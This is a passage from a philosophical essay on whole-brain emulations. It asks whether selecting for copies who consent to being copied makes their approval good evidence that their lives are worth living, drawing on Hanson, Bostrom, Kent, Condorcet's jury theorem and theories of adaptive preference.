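If the planners choose A, the 990 extra copies that B would have created never exist, so they can't complain about it or, if their lives would have been miserable, be thankful to have been spared. Planners can therefore expect thanks for making contented copies but no response from the copies they decide not to make. A planner guided only by thanks would keep making copies as long as each new one was slightly glad to exist.

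Hughes thinks we owe nothing to minds that never exist. Many philosophers hold a related view, the procreative asymmetry. As Philip Li states it in an abstract listed on PhilArchive, we have no moral reason to create a life just because it would be happy, but we do have a moral reason not to create one just because it would be miserable. On this view, the planners have no moral reason to choose B just because they can predict that the copies will be glad to exist. If they also expect a few of the thousand copies to be wretched, they have a moral reason to avoid B.

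Applied strictly, the asymmetry seems to count against nearly every birth, since any child might be miserable. Its defenders can avoid this by saying that a good chance of happiness can offset a small risk of misery but is not a reason to create anyone. The copies' expected gladness could then help make copying permissible, but the planners would do nothing wrong, as far as those copies are concerned, if they made none.

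Hanson can fairly answer that the silence of the 990 proves nothing, because they would be silent whether or not they had missed something worth having. In the same way, the thousand copies under B would be thankful whether or not A was the better policy. To show that the planners should make the extra copies, Hanson has to show that adding lives worth living is good even when it means giving up much better ones, and a copy's gratitude for its own life doesn't show this.

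## How selection fills the population with minds that say yes

In the planners' example, we assumed that every copy would approve of having been made. Employers could get that approval without assuming it, by offering their terms to many people and copying only those who agreed. After enough rounds of copying, almost everyone alive would be descended from someone who said yes.

In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson wrote that a future run by people like us might be glorious because they would value what we value. He then asked whether our descendants will want what we want. For emulations, the answer depends largely on who gets copied.

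### Who gets copied

Suppose engineers have scanned three lawyers, Ann, Ben and Cora. A copy of any of them costs 20 a year to run and writes ten contracts a year. Ann's reservation wage is 200 a year, Ben's is 60 and Cora's is 25. While contracts sell for more than 20 each, all three approve copies. As the copies increase the supply of contracts, the price falls. Ann stops approving copies when it reaches 20, Ben when it reaches 6, and Cora when it reaches 2.50. Nearly every new lawyer is therefore a copy of Cora, even though Ann has not changed her mind.

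Skill matters as well as willingness. Hanson explains in a footnote to his 1994 paper that he means wages per product, not per hour. A fourth lawyer, Dev, wants 30 a year but writes fifteen contracts in that time, so he needs only 2 for each and his copies can undercut Cora's.

It takes at least two very eager people to bring the price down. Gizmodo quotes Hanson's rule that an em's pay covers its costs plus "whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete". If Ben were Cora's only rival, her clan could charge just under 6, provided its members agreed to limit their numbers. Hanson expected some clans to centralise their copying decisions for this reason. Once Dev arrives, the price can fall to Cora's 2.50, and his clan can take the market by charging slightly less.

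Lenders also select among the candidates. Suppose a copy borrows 50 for its hardware and earns 10 a year more than its running costs. Ignoring interest, it would take twenty-five years to repay the loan if it spent 8 of that 10 on itself, but less than six if it spent 1. Hanson therefore expected investors to seek out capable people with the most extreme and "pliable" values, because they would be the most likely to repay. Investors who could recognise such people could choose them from the start, without waiting for competition to eliminate the others.

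Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting at Econlib, asked why ems would want there to be as many ems as possible. In Malthus's theory, the population grows because people want sex. Copying isn't a by-product of anything ems enjoy, but the em population can grow without anyone wanting it to be large. Cora only has to approve the next copy, and somebody has to expect a profit from it.

People who refuse need not end up poor. In a remark quoted in *Racing Toward The Spike*, Hanson says that someone who limits their copying might turn their savings into fabulous wealth for a few descendants. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways one kind of mind can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks. Ann's few descendants could lose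 in the second way and still live very comfortably, though Bostrom doubts that such a minority could hold out forever.

### A thousand founders

The speed of this process depends on how much faster the willing copy themselves. In an invented example, a thousand founders each start with one em. One is eager, and her clan doubles every month. The other 999 are reluctant, and their clans double every two months. After *t* months there are 2^*t* eager ems and 999 × 2^(*t*/2) reluctant ones.

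| Months | Eager ems | Reluctant ems | Eager share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 31,968 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,022,976 | 50.6% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 32,735,232 | 97.0% |

The eager clan would be easy to overlook for most of the first year. It grows to half the population after about 20 months and to about 97% ten months later.

Suppose the eager founder's reservation wage is 25 and everyone else's is 60. Over 30 months, the average among the ems would fall from almost 60 to about 26 without any individual's mind changing. Someone who surveyed them only at the start and end might wrongly conclude that they had learned to expect less.

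The hardware may run out long before there are a billion ems, but that doesn't help the reluctant clans much. If a shortage shuts down the same fraction of both groups, each group's share of the population stays the same, and eager ems will fill most of the space that becomes free.

The eager clan's advantage in this illustration is large, but a commenter in *Superintelligence 18* argued that a tiny one would be enough. If 99% of people make one copy a year and the other 1% average 1.1, the 1% will eventually swamp everyone else. This is correct, but each round of copying improves their ratio to the rest by only 5%, so they need about 94 rounds to equal everyone else in number. If a round takes a month and the em era lasts two years, the upper end of Hanson's guess, their share would rise from 1% to only about 3%. In such a short era, competition would displace people who refuse subsistence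 wages, but the slightly more willing would gain little on the willing unless investors deliberately selected them.

### Malthusian selection

Hanson's 1994 account of how values evolve draws on an economic model by Hansson and Stuart (1990). In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, they ask which preferences survive when population size depends on how people choose to live. In the long run, everyone in the model has the preferences that lead to the most descendants with the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can support.

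The survivors in this model work and save as if they gave the satisfactions of distant generations the same weight as their own. Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving* that harsh environments select for people who prefer to work and accumulate capital, so populations there are sparse but each person has a lot of capital. The model's term for satisfaction is "felicity", but economists use that word for a quantity used to explain people's choices, so the result doesn't require the survivors to be cheerful.

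Hanson concludes from the model that if children inherit their parents' values, a species should eventually come to have the values that produce the largest population its technology can sustain, and the fastest growth as that technology improves. He thinks humans are far from this point because a few centuries of rising wealth are only about a dozen generations. A small group could still reach it in time. The Hutterites, a religious community in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century.

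Bostrom also thinks that modern humans are out of equilibrium. If people wanted as many offspring as possible, he points out, men would donate all the sperm they could to sperm banks, and most men don't want to. He estimates that uploads free to copy themselves could double their numbers in days or less. A government that guaranteed each upload a minimum income and didn't limit copying would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

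Copying removes the delays that protect human values from this kind of selection, and a copy inherits all of its original's values, with no second parent to dilute them. Hanson says that growth could stop at either of two limits. It would reach a limit of values if almost no capable em thought further copies worth making at the going wage. It would reach a limit of subsistence if any cut in living standards made ems so much less productive that they couldn't afford even the lower standard. He thinks that with today's mix of values, growth would stop at the limit of values. But he expects the mix to change and soon be dominated by the few founders whose values are most extreme, who are willing to work for the least.

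If scanning is expensive compared with copying, Hanson says, billions of copies of the first few dozen people uploaded could fill almost every kind of job before later candidates gain any experience. He also thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people who arranged to be frozen after death in the hope of revival, because legal permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get. If so, the first candidates would include many people who had gone to unusual lengths to stay alive.

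Even after copies of the most willing founders fill the population, their values can still drift with age or change under extreme circumstances. Hanson expected copies in a family of a million to try hard to differ from one another, as he says twins do when they grow up together. Competition can then select among these new differences, even within one clan.

Hanson predicts that selection will work against both ems who are too shy about copying and those who "go wild" because they like the idea of having lots of copies. Suppose two clans can each afford a hundred new copies in a trade with twenty vacancies. The first makes all hundred, and eighty of them find no work and can't pay for their hardware. The second makes twenty, invests the rest of its money and adds copies as the trade expands. The first clan is larger for a while, but the second has the capital to keep growing. Over many rounds,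 Hanson thinks, the winners will be the clans whose values lead them to earn the best long-term return on everything they pay for, including new skills and leisure. They would cut frills that don't help them produce more, but they would not become as poor as possible.

Competition would also change attitudes to death. Suppose a venture has an even chance of tripling the money invested or losing it all. A clan that stakes everything on each of ten such ventures in a row has one chance in 1,024 of surviving. A clan that sends out a thousand copies on separate ventures, each with a thousandth of its money, will lose about half the copies but finish with about 1.5 times its original money. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolved values would be roughly logarithmic in the returns over short periods. On a logarithmic scale no gain can make up for losing everything, so a clan with such values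 would never risk its whole fortune at once, though it could risk any single copy. Its members would therefore need to be careful about the clan's survival but relaxed about the risk of losing their own hardware.

### Why would a mind say yes?

An employer who copies Cora gets somebody who does good work and agrees to low pay. The employer doesn't need to know why she agrees. She may enjoy the work, or she may want so badly to go on living that she will put up with it. She may not care what happens to her copies, or she may tend to do as she's told.

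Hanson describes the winners as people "willing to work for low wages, who value life even when life is hard", which suggests attachment to life. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, found this troubling and argued with Hanson about it online in 2012. Minds that badly want to live will accept subsistence pay whether or not they are happy. Armstrong feared that competition would fill the world with unhappy uploads that love life, and that enormous numbers of them would die when they could no longer support themselves.

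Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think most human lives in history hadn't been worth living either, and that he would naturally want people like himself to keep dominating the world. Armstrong said he wished those earlier lives had been better, not more numerous, and that he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, academics or anyone like him if that avoided the Malthusian future. Hanson said of the deaths that any competitive world contains a lot of death on a large enough scale, and that whether individuals feel terror at the prospect depends on their psychology. When someone pressed him to compare the em era with life now, he said it would add trillions of lives worth living, of about the same quality as ours, and that this sounded good to him.

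The comparison with our ancestors doesn't settle whether the uploads would be happy. People who clung to life through famines presumably left more children than people who gave up, so humans too could have evolved to love life without being happy. Hanson's answer about terror has a different weakness, because an em that shrugs off its own deletion isn't the life-loving em that Armstrong was worried about. Hanson predicts that ems will value life even when it is hard and that they will treat the end of a copy as little worse than a forgotten party. These predictions are consistent only if ems mostly value the life of the clan. An em with an ordinary attachment to its own future would take the hard job and then dread losing it.

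In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers whether working minds would be happy and leaves the question open. *Superintelligence 18* summarizes the considerations, including how people feel about work now, the likelihood that employers would choose people who like work, the absence of present sources of misery such as injury, and whether happiness would help an em work harder.

That last consideration could point either way. Imagine two founders who both accept 25 a year. One loves drafting contracts, while the other is so terrified of mistakes that she checks every clause three times. If clients prefer the second lawyer's contracts, her copies will fill the profession, and millions of ems will share her fear.

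In his 2004 paper, Bostrom describes a still bleaker possibility, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Humans enjoy jokes, games, friendship, art and sport for their own sake, and the tendency to do these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not keep helping. The fittest workers of the future might spend all their time on repetitive drudgery, improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom supposes that they would outcompete any workers who kept time for other interests.

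Bostrom doubts that much play would survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is useful to him because only a fit bird can grow one, and people may write poems or throw lavish parties partly for similar reasons. But many such displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce without mates. An upload could also pay an auditor to inspect its mind and certify its abilities, just as lenders today look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. And some displays, such as the macho posturing that leads to gang violence, aren't worth saving. Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities, not predictions, to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good.

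Indifference to one's copies would produce a stranger population. Suppose Cora agrees to be copied only for the fee and doesn't care what happens to the copies. Her copy wakes up in a miserable job and hates it. But the copy has inherited her indifference, so it also agrees to be copied when offered a fee. After many rounds, there could be a million ems who approved further copying but wish they had never been made. This population would satisfy the first premise of the argument from consent, that the original agrees, but not the third, that the copies are glad.

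Employers might also value ems that don't object to being deleted. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Carl Shulman describes saving an emulation repeatedly so that its owner can find the moment when it was most productive. The owner could then wake a copy from that moment for each short task and delete it afterwards. He also imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the others. Both methods select among the moods and histories of a single person, and they work most smoothly when that person doesn't object.

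### Robot-like workers and ordinary ones

Bryan Caplan thinks employers would select for docility above everything else. In a short list of objections at Econlib (2016), he says they will choose "robot-like humans" to emulate, so it is silly to discuss ems' love lives or religion. In his longer review there, he describes the likely founders as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as people do because they are copies of people. Caplan objects that Hanson also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample, which needn't resemble the rest of us.

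Hanson discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence 18*, replying to the suggestion that employers would look for ems willing to donate everything to them. He called this fanciful because workers near subsistence have little to donate. He said what matters is whether people will make copies who earn low wages, and that if a large fraction will, employers need hardly any selection to find them.

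An employer who insists on a rare temperament has fewer skilled people to choose from. Suppose a million people apply for scanning, and temperament is unrelated to skill. If half of them would accept their copies working for low wages, an employer can choose the best lawyer from 500,000 people. If only one in a thousand is docile enough to satisfy Caplan's employer, that employer can choose from 1,000. The best lawyer in the smaller group will probably be noticeably worse, and on Hanson's account, copies of the better lawyer can undercut copies of the other.

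Docility can still be worth its drawbacks to an owner who would otherwise have to pay for guards. Whether employers look for it may therefore depend on whether ems are free. A free em that finances its own copies needs skill, thrift and a willingness to live cheaply. It could be ruined by a habit of obeying whoever gives it orders, though an owner would profit from that habit. Hansson and Stuart's model fits free ems better than owned ones, since the model has no breeder choosing who reproduces.

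An em's employer might be its own clan. One commenter in *Superintelligence 18* thought ems would resist working for others' benefit, because evolution gave humans strong defences against that kind of sacrifice. Another replied that an em working for its clan is doing something close to helping relatives, which evolution has often favoured. If so, the most self-sacrificing ems might be those working for their own clans, without any outside employer having selected them.

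Hanson's later remark seems to conflict with his 1994 claim that few productive people would work at subsistence levels. He eased the apparent conflict by coming to picture subsistence as hard work in comfortable surroundings, which more people would presumably accept. The first employers might find plenty of ordinary people willing, and competition among those people might then favour the more extreme if the em era lasted long enough for small differences to add up.

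### Telling the reasons apart

To test Caplan's prediction, somebody could compare the founders of the largest clans with equally skilled people who also applied for scanning. If Hanson is right that willingness is common, the founders should have had about as many friends, hobbies and quarrels with their bosses as the others did. If Caplan is right, their old colleagues should remember them as people who never said no. If employers pay more for a docile clan than for an independent one that does the same work equally well, they are selecting for docility itself.

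Changing who asks the question could reveal docility in an individual em. Suppose one recruiter plainly hopes the em will approve more copies, and another, with the same authority over it, plainly hopes it will refuse. If the em gives each recruiter the answer that recruiter wants, it is obliging them rather than judging the offer.

The random draw described earlier, which gives the original the same chance as every copy of landing each post, would show whether she values the copies' lives as she values her own. If she approves nine dreary posts when she is sure to keep her own job, but refuses when she might get one of them, she does not. She may still care about the copies and be reasoning as a parent would. Raising the fee while making the posts worse would distinguish this from indifference. A parent who means to give her child a good life would refuse at some point, while someone who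 is indifferent would keep agreeing as long as the fee kept rising.

Enjoyment of work is harder to distinguish from attachment to life, because both can keep an em working. The employer could guarantee the em a fixed lifespan and income, then offer to cut its working hours without reducing either. An em that worked only to stay alive would accept, while one that loved the work would refuse. A workaholic who can't relax might also refuse, so we would also want to know how the work feels to the em.

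Shulman's saved states could provide some of that evidence. Employers would have a commercial reason to record which moments of an em's life produced its best work. If they mostly kept states from happy moments, that would support the hope that competition favours happy workers. But they might find that the lawyer wrote her best contracts when she was most afraid of losing her job.

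## How much a clan's approval of itself shows

Suppose a million copies of Cora, the lawyer who accepts the lowest wage, all say they are glad to exist. Employers copied Cora because she agrees to such terms, so her copies' testimony is biased. It can still be evidence that their lives are good, but its strength depends on how often they would say they were glad even if their lives were bad.

### What one answer is worth

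Bayes' rule shows how far an answer should change our minds. We start with the odds that the copies' lives are worth living, then multiply them by a ratio that compares how likely approval would be in each case:

odds after = odds before × (approval rate if the lives are worth living ÷ approval rate if they are not)

In a hypothetical group of 200 clans, half have lives worth living and half do not. If 90% of the first half and 30% of the second approve, then 120 clans approve, and 90 of those have lives worth living. Approval therefore raises the probability that a clan's lives are worth living from 50% to 75%.

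Now suppose that employers have copied only people who tend to approve of whatever they get, and that this raises the two rates to 99% and 90%. Of the 189 clans that approve, 99 have lives worth living. That is about 52%, compared with the 50% we would have estimated before asking anybody.

Disapproval would still be informative, because people chosen for saying yes would probably say no only if something had gone badly wrong. With the same rates, one good clan and ten bad ones would disapprove, so the chance that a disapproving clan has lives worth living is about 9%.

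These rates are invented. The most important one, how often ems approve of bad lives, is hard to measure because we would need a way to tell which lives are bad without relying on the ems' approval. An investigator could find people whom no employer had selected and pay each of them to let a copy do Cora's job for a week. If most of those copies hated it, Cora's approval would look less reliable, though she might just like contracts more than they do.

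### Wanting more copies and more time

In an online exchange about Hanson's forecast, one participant doubted that ems' wish to stay alive shows anything about whether their lives are good. Another replied that it is some evidence, though imperfect, and that it would be better evidence if ems wanted more copies of themselves or wanted to run faster. The sceptic asked what could count against this, since ems who want copies will spread however miserable they are. The other answered that it would count against it if most ems turned out to be slaves whose owners decided when to copy them.

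The reply is right that wanting to live is some evidence of a good life, as long as people with good lives are even slightly more likely to want to live. But a wish for more copies is probably worse evidence than a wish to live, because selection favours it directly. We would learn more if a clan that had always approved copies stopped while its pay stayed the same.

Wanting to run faster is more promising evidence that an em likes its life, because an em that hated its hours would have little reason to pay to fit more of them into each calendar year. Employers with tight deadlines will favour ems who like running fast at work, so we should ask whether ems also want to run faster in their time off. A thrifty em might still refuse to pay for extra leisure that it would enjoy, and competition favours thrift. To avoid this problem, we could offer the em a free hour that it can't sell or use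 for work. If it refused, that would suggest it didn't like its leisure. If it accepted, we would know that it either liked its leisure or was too attached to life to refuse any hour, but we still wouldn't know how it felt about its job.

We can multiply the ratios from these two signs only if, once we know how good an em's life is, its approval doesn't help predict whether it will take the free hour. If ems with good lives are twice as likely to take the hour, multiplying by the ratio of 1.1 from Cora's approval gives odds of 2.2 to 1, or about 69%. But if attachment to life produces both the approval and the choice to take the hour, this calculation counts much of the same evidence twice.

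### A million copies of one witness

The same mistake is much more serious when we count copies. Approval from a selected clan is weak evidence, but if each copy were a separate witness, a hundred approvals would multiply the odds by 1.1 a hundred times, giving nearly 14,000 to 1 that lives in the clan are worth living.

A voting theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows what is wrong with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it. The theorem applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same chance of being right, which is better than one half. The voters must also be independent, meaning that whether some are right makes no difference to how likely the others are to be right. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right the larger the group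 is, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Voters who are kept apart may still not be independent. For example, jurors who never speak to each other may all believe the same lying witness. Copies share far more than jurors do, including memories, temperament and habits of judgement. If we asked a million copies the same question immediately after copying, they would all give the same answer, and it would be no more reliable than one copy's answer.

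Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as their model jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared evidence isn't misleading. Something similar should hold for a shared temperament. If there is a 30% chance that Cora's temperament would make her approve of her life whatever it was like, asking more copies of her won't reduce that chance.

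Copies do become more independent as they spend years in different posts. One may have a kind manager and another a cruel one, so they can give different answers about their own lives and both be right. If Cora's copies at one firm are cheerful and her copies at another are miserable, the difference can hardly come from the temperament they all started with, so it probably comes from the firms. An employer who wanted to know which office was worse could therefore learn more from a clan than from any group of human staff. But if a clan's copies are equally glad everywhere, their approval doesn't show whether all their posts are good or their founder was someone who would be glad of anything.

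Asking other clans too would help us tell which. Their answers would help less if every employer had selected for the same eagerness, because the clans would then share a bias despite having different founders.

### The copies nobody asked

Suppose Cora's clan has made 1,000 copies. By the time of a survey, 300 have ended, and 690 of the remaining 700 say they are glad to exist. The employer can truthfully report 98.6% approval among the copies it surveyed, although only 69% of all the copies made are known to approve. The true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 69%, if none of the 300 that ended would have approved, to 99%, if all of them would have.

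How much the survey shows depends on why the missing copies ended. If the employer chose 300 copies at random and shut them down, those copies probably felt much as the others did. But if they ended because they quit, ran out of money or chose to die, the survey has missed the people most likely to complain.

In a competitive economy, the copies missing from a survey could far outnumber those it includes. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think economic pressure could lead owners to replace "obsolete" minds so often that enormous numbers of them live only briefly. Suppose a firm has room for 1,000 copies and replaces all of them at the start of each month. By December it has made 12,000 copies that year, and a survey that month reaches only one in twelve of them.

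Surveys would also over-represent long-lived copies. A copy that lasts ten years could take part in ten annual surveys, while a spur made for an hour's work would probably miss them all. This bias matters more if we want to know whether anybody has a complaint than if we want to know how much of the clan's experience was good. A short life can still contain a serious wrong, but if the 700 survivors have each lived for ten years and the missing 300 lasted an hour each, the survivors account for nearly all the time that anyone in the clan has lived.

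The firm could ask every copy for its opinion before ending it and record the answers. That would supply most of the missing evidence, provided that the copies didn't think their answers would affect what happened next. A copy that hoped for a reprieve might praise the firm, and one that knew it had five minutes left might not give the question much thought.

### Do near-identical lives count in full?

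Approval from a million copies may provide little more evidence than approval from one, but it doesn't follow that they share one life. If they all dread Monday morning, there seem to be a million experiences of dread, even if each one is predictable. Some philosophers doubt this when the lives are nearly the same.

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent imagines Alice, who is 21 and dying of a disease that has left her brain intact. Engineers can scan her and let her live out a good life in a simulated world that has no effect on ours. They could run Alice's life many times, or scan many different people and run each of their lives once. The runs of Alice would be identical, down to the result of every coin toss. If each life has the value *V*, then *N* runs of Alice are worth *NV*, and so are *N* different lives. Running Alice is cheaper, because the engineers have to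 scan only one brain, so it seems they should choose her.

Kent thinks many people will resist this conclusion. Some will hold that repeating Alice's life adds nothing, and others only that it adds less than a new person's life would. He calls these views "replication futility" and "replication inferiority". He says that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would feel at best slightly more grateful if they also promised to run that same year again elsewhere. It also seems unfair to give Alice many lives and everyone else none.

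Kent also raises a puzzle about counting. If we think of each wire in a computer as several thinner wires side by side, each carrying the same signal, is the computer running one Alice or several? If nothing settles this, perhaps the number of runs isn't what matters.

If a glitch briefly alters one shade of red in one of Alice's lives, adding that life is hardly more valuable than adding an exact repeat. Kent concludes that whatever we believe about identical lives should be at least approximately true of nearly identical ones.

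Bostrom and Shulman propose instead that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online essay, supports the intuition that extra copies add little and that destroying some does little harm as long as one survives.

Kent's example involves good lives, and the intuition that repeats add nothing is much weaker for bad ones. Suppose a pirate tortures a stolen copy for an hour, then runs exactly the same hour a million times. If that intuition were right, he would have done no more harm than if he had stopped after the first hour, which few people would accept. Someone could hold that repeated suffering counts in full and repeated happiness doesn't, but they would need to explain why.

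Most of Cora's copies differ from Alice's repeats because they have different clients and colleagues, and after a few years they will have different friends and regrets. Kent's argument fits spurs better, such as a thousand copies who each spend an hour checking a similar contract. If the first such hour were worth 1 and each further hour were worth half as much as the one before, even an endless supply would add up to no more than 2. That would weaken Hanson's case for a huge population, which depends on adding up lives worth living. Kent makes a related point about the repugnant conclusion, that if lives barely worth living are all drab in much the same way, a vast number of them may be worth less than the sum of their individual values.

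Kent admits that he has no fully satisfactory answer, and he warns against using such arguments to belittle groups of living people. An employer with a million copies would be strongly tempted to belittle them this way. Even if similar lives give us less reason to make another copy, a copy that already exists can still suffer and object, and it is just as entitled to a hearing when others would say the same thing.

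### Who speaks for the clan?

"The clan approves" could mean that its founder approves, most of its members do, or all of them do. Hanson and Hughes discussed a related problem in their 2006 debate. Hanson leaned towards treating copies mostly as separate individuals because they would diverge quickly, though he thought nobody should feel very confident about this. Hughes agreed, except for copies so closely linked that they never develop separate selves.

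Hughes still found it troubling that a clan could look like one very rich individual or a huge number of very poor ones. Suppose Cora's clan has a million members with savings of 1 each, for a total of 1,000,000, while Ann's has ten members with 10,000 each, for a total of 100,000. If we tax rich clans to help poor ones, Cora's copies pay Ann's, even though each of Ann's copies has 10,000 times as much. Hughes wondered whether we might need a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

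A participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating each clan as a single citizen, however many copies it contained. Each clan would have one vote and a guaranteed income, perhaps a fixed share of the economy, and could organise itself as it liked. This would remove the political advantage of making copies. Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

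Under the proposal, a clan that couldn't afford all its members could end some of them without outside interference. Another participant asked how the law would distinguish a copy, whom the clan could end, from a child, whom it could not, since a copy may change until it has little in common with the original. The proposer suggested letting a limited number of copies leave each year, with the limit depending on economic growth. Those who applied too late could stay in the clan until a place opened up, or wait while running very slowly or not at all. A copy desperate to leave its clan could therefore wait years.

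Treating a clan as one citizen therefore works better for some purposes than others. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds might share some rights and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property or a reputation, much as we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did. A single vote for the clan might be reasonable too. But each copy lives through its own working days, and a copy can be miserable even if the rest of the clan thinks it is happy.

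The founder is a poor spokesman for the copies on this subject, because she may never have done any of their jobs. If the scan destroyed her brain, only the copies can speak for her. A majority of the copies can fairly choose the clan's lawyers or investments. It can also report that most copies are content, but it can't consent for those who aren't.

Letting every copy veto all further copying by the clan would protect the minority, but large clans would almost never grow. If only one copy in 100,000 objected, a clan of a million would have about ten objectors. It is more practical to let each copy refuse a post for itself and refuse to be copied again. The clan would then keep growing through the members who agreed, so we could infer little from its size about what the others thought.

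### People outside the clan

A clan can't agree to anything on behalf of people outside it, however it makes its decisions. Suppose 10,000 human lawyers lose their work to a million copies of Cora. If 99% of the copies approve of the copying and all the human lawyers oppose it, a vote of everyone affected passes with 98% in favour. Another million copies with the same approval rate would raise this to about 98.5%. Each human lawyer would have lost as much as before, but their objections would make up a smaller share of the vote.

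Their losses could be severe. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the wage at which a digital mind can survive may be too low to keep a human alive. A lawyer with no savings would then need redistribution to survive. In 1994 Hanson suggested taxing uploads and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out, but he told Hughes that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

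Taxing Cora's copies would raise very little. If each of the million copies earns 21 a year and costs 20 to run, taking everything they have left would raise 1 million a year, or 100 for each of the 10,000 human lawyers they replaced. The lawyers' former clients have gained far more. If each lawyer earned 50,000 a year, the clients paid 500 million a year in total. They now pay the copies 21 million, so they save 479 million a year, or 47,900 for each lawyer who lost a job.

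In this example, Hanson is right that everyone could end up better off, or very nearly. The clients could replace almost all of the lawyers' lost income and still have the extra work that a million copies can do. But the clients have no reason to pay unless somebody makes them, and Hughes had little confidence that the people in power would do so.

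## Preferences produced by hardship, by selection and by design

Cora accepts 25 a year for work that most lawyers would refuse at that price. Many people would suspect that she had learned to expect too little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when poor options have shaped it in a way that casts doubt on its authority. The copies do approve, as premise 3 of the argument from consent says. But if their gladness is adaptive, premise 3 could be true and still give little support to premise 4, that their lives are good.

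Whether Cora fits the description depends on her history. Suppose she grew up in comfort and has always loved hard work. She was free to take long holidays, but by the third day she was usually looking for something to draft. Her copies work twelve hours of each subjective day, about what Hanson expects of ems, and they say they would choose the same hours again. Ann used to want 200 a year and long summers. Suppose that after three years without clients she also accepts 25, and now says that long summers were never as good as people make out.

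### Four accounts of adaptive preference

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected to how the fox's mind changed. A process that the fox doesn't notice adjusts his wants to what he can get, which spares him the frustration of wanting what he can't. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, and with learning from experience what one likes. Tastes learned from experience usually survive when better options appear, whereas preferences like the fox's tend to reverse.

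We could test Ann by offering her a post at 200 a year with August off. If she accepts eagerly and can't remember why she stopped liking summers, her contentment at 25 a year was probably sour grapes. Cora passes easily, because for years she could have had more and didn't want it.

The economist Amartya Sen worried less about how such preferences arise than about the deprivation they can hide. People who are deprived for a long time often learn to enjoy small mercies and stop wanting what they don't expect to get, so we will underestimate their deprivation if we only ask whether they are satisfied. Sen cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India.

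In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's approach, describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. Women there did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma accepted this as how things were and didn't complain. Nussbaum judges preferences like hers against a list of things that everyone should be able to do, including play. She insists that the list concerns opportunities, so a person with time to play may still choose to be a workaholic. Nussbaum considers that very different from working long hours because there is no alternative.

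Cora passes Nussbaum's test and her copies fail it, even though they want exactly the same things. Cora could have cut her hours whenever she liked, but a copy that earns 25 and costs 20 to run can't afford to work half as much. The copy doesn't mind, and poverty didn't cause that attitude, so Nussbaum would find fault with its job rather than its taste for work.

Serene Khader looks at both the history of a preference and its content. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up after thinking it over in better conditions. Ann's new attitude to summers may well meet the second and third criteria. Cora's love of work meets neither, because she formed it in comfort and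 kept it there. It is harder to say whether endless twelve-hour days are consistent with basic flourishing. Khader intends a modest standard of flourishing that people from different cultures could accept, and many farmers and surgeons would fall short of a stricter one.

Donald Bruckner thinks philosophers have been too quick to dismiss adapted preferences. He argues that many are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can tell which by asking whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting has adapted to what she can still do, but it would be strange to tell her that her love of conducting doesn't count. Bruckner admits that not just any reflection will do, since people can endorse irrational preferences on reflection too, but requiring full information about every alternative would be asking too much.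 Cora passes his test, and Ann may too. If Ann knows that the lean years changed her mind, thinks this over and is glad of it, her new preference deserves as much respect as the violinist's.

### Changed minds and selected minds

Cora's love of work isn't an adaptive preference on most of these accounts, and an hour-old copy of her has the same love with the same history. Yet a million people who are content with very little look just like the people Sen worried about.

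An example from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) helps explain the resemblance. A classroom admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entrance test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. To explain that, we would have to look at the child's parents and teachers. Hardship changes Ann's preferences as a teacher changes a pupil's abilities. Copying Cora works like the entrance test, because employers change who is in the workforce without changing anyone's mind.

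Suppose that 1,000 lawyers live in a town and only ten of them like working all year round. In one version, a run of bad years converts 960 of the others. In another, nobody converts, but employers copy the original ten until there are 32,010 of them alongside the 990 who still want summers off. Either way, 97% of the town's lawyers now favour working all year. If we then offered everyone a well-paid post with long summers, approval would stay at 97% in the town full of copies but might fall a long way in the town that had the bad years, because some of the conversions there were sour grapes.

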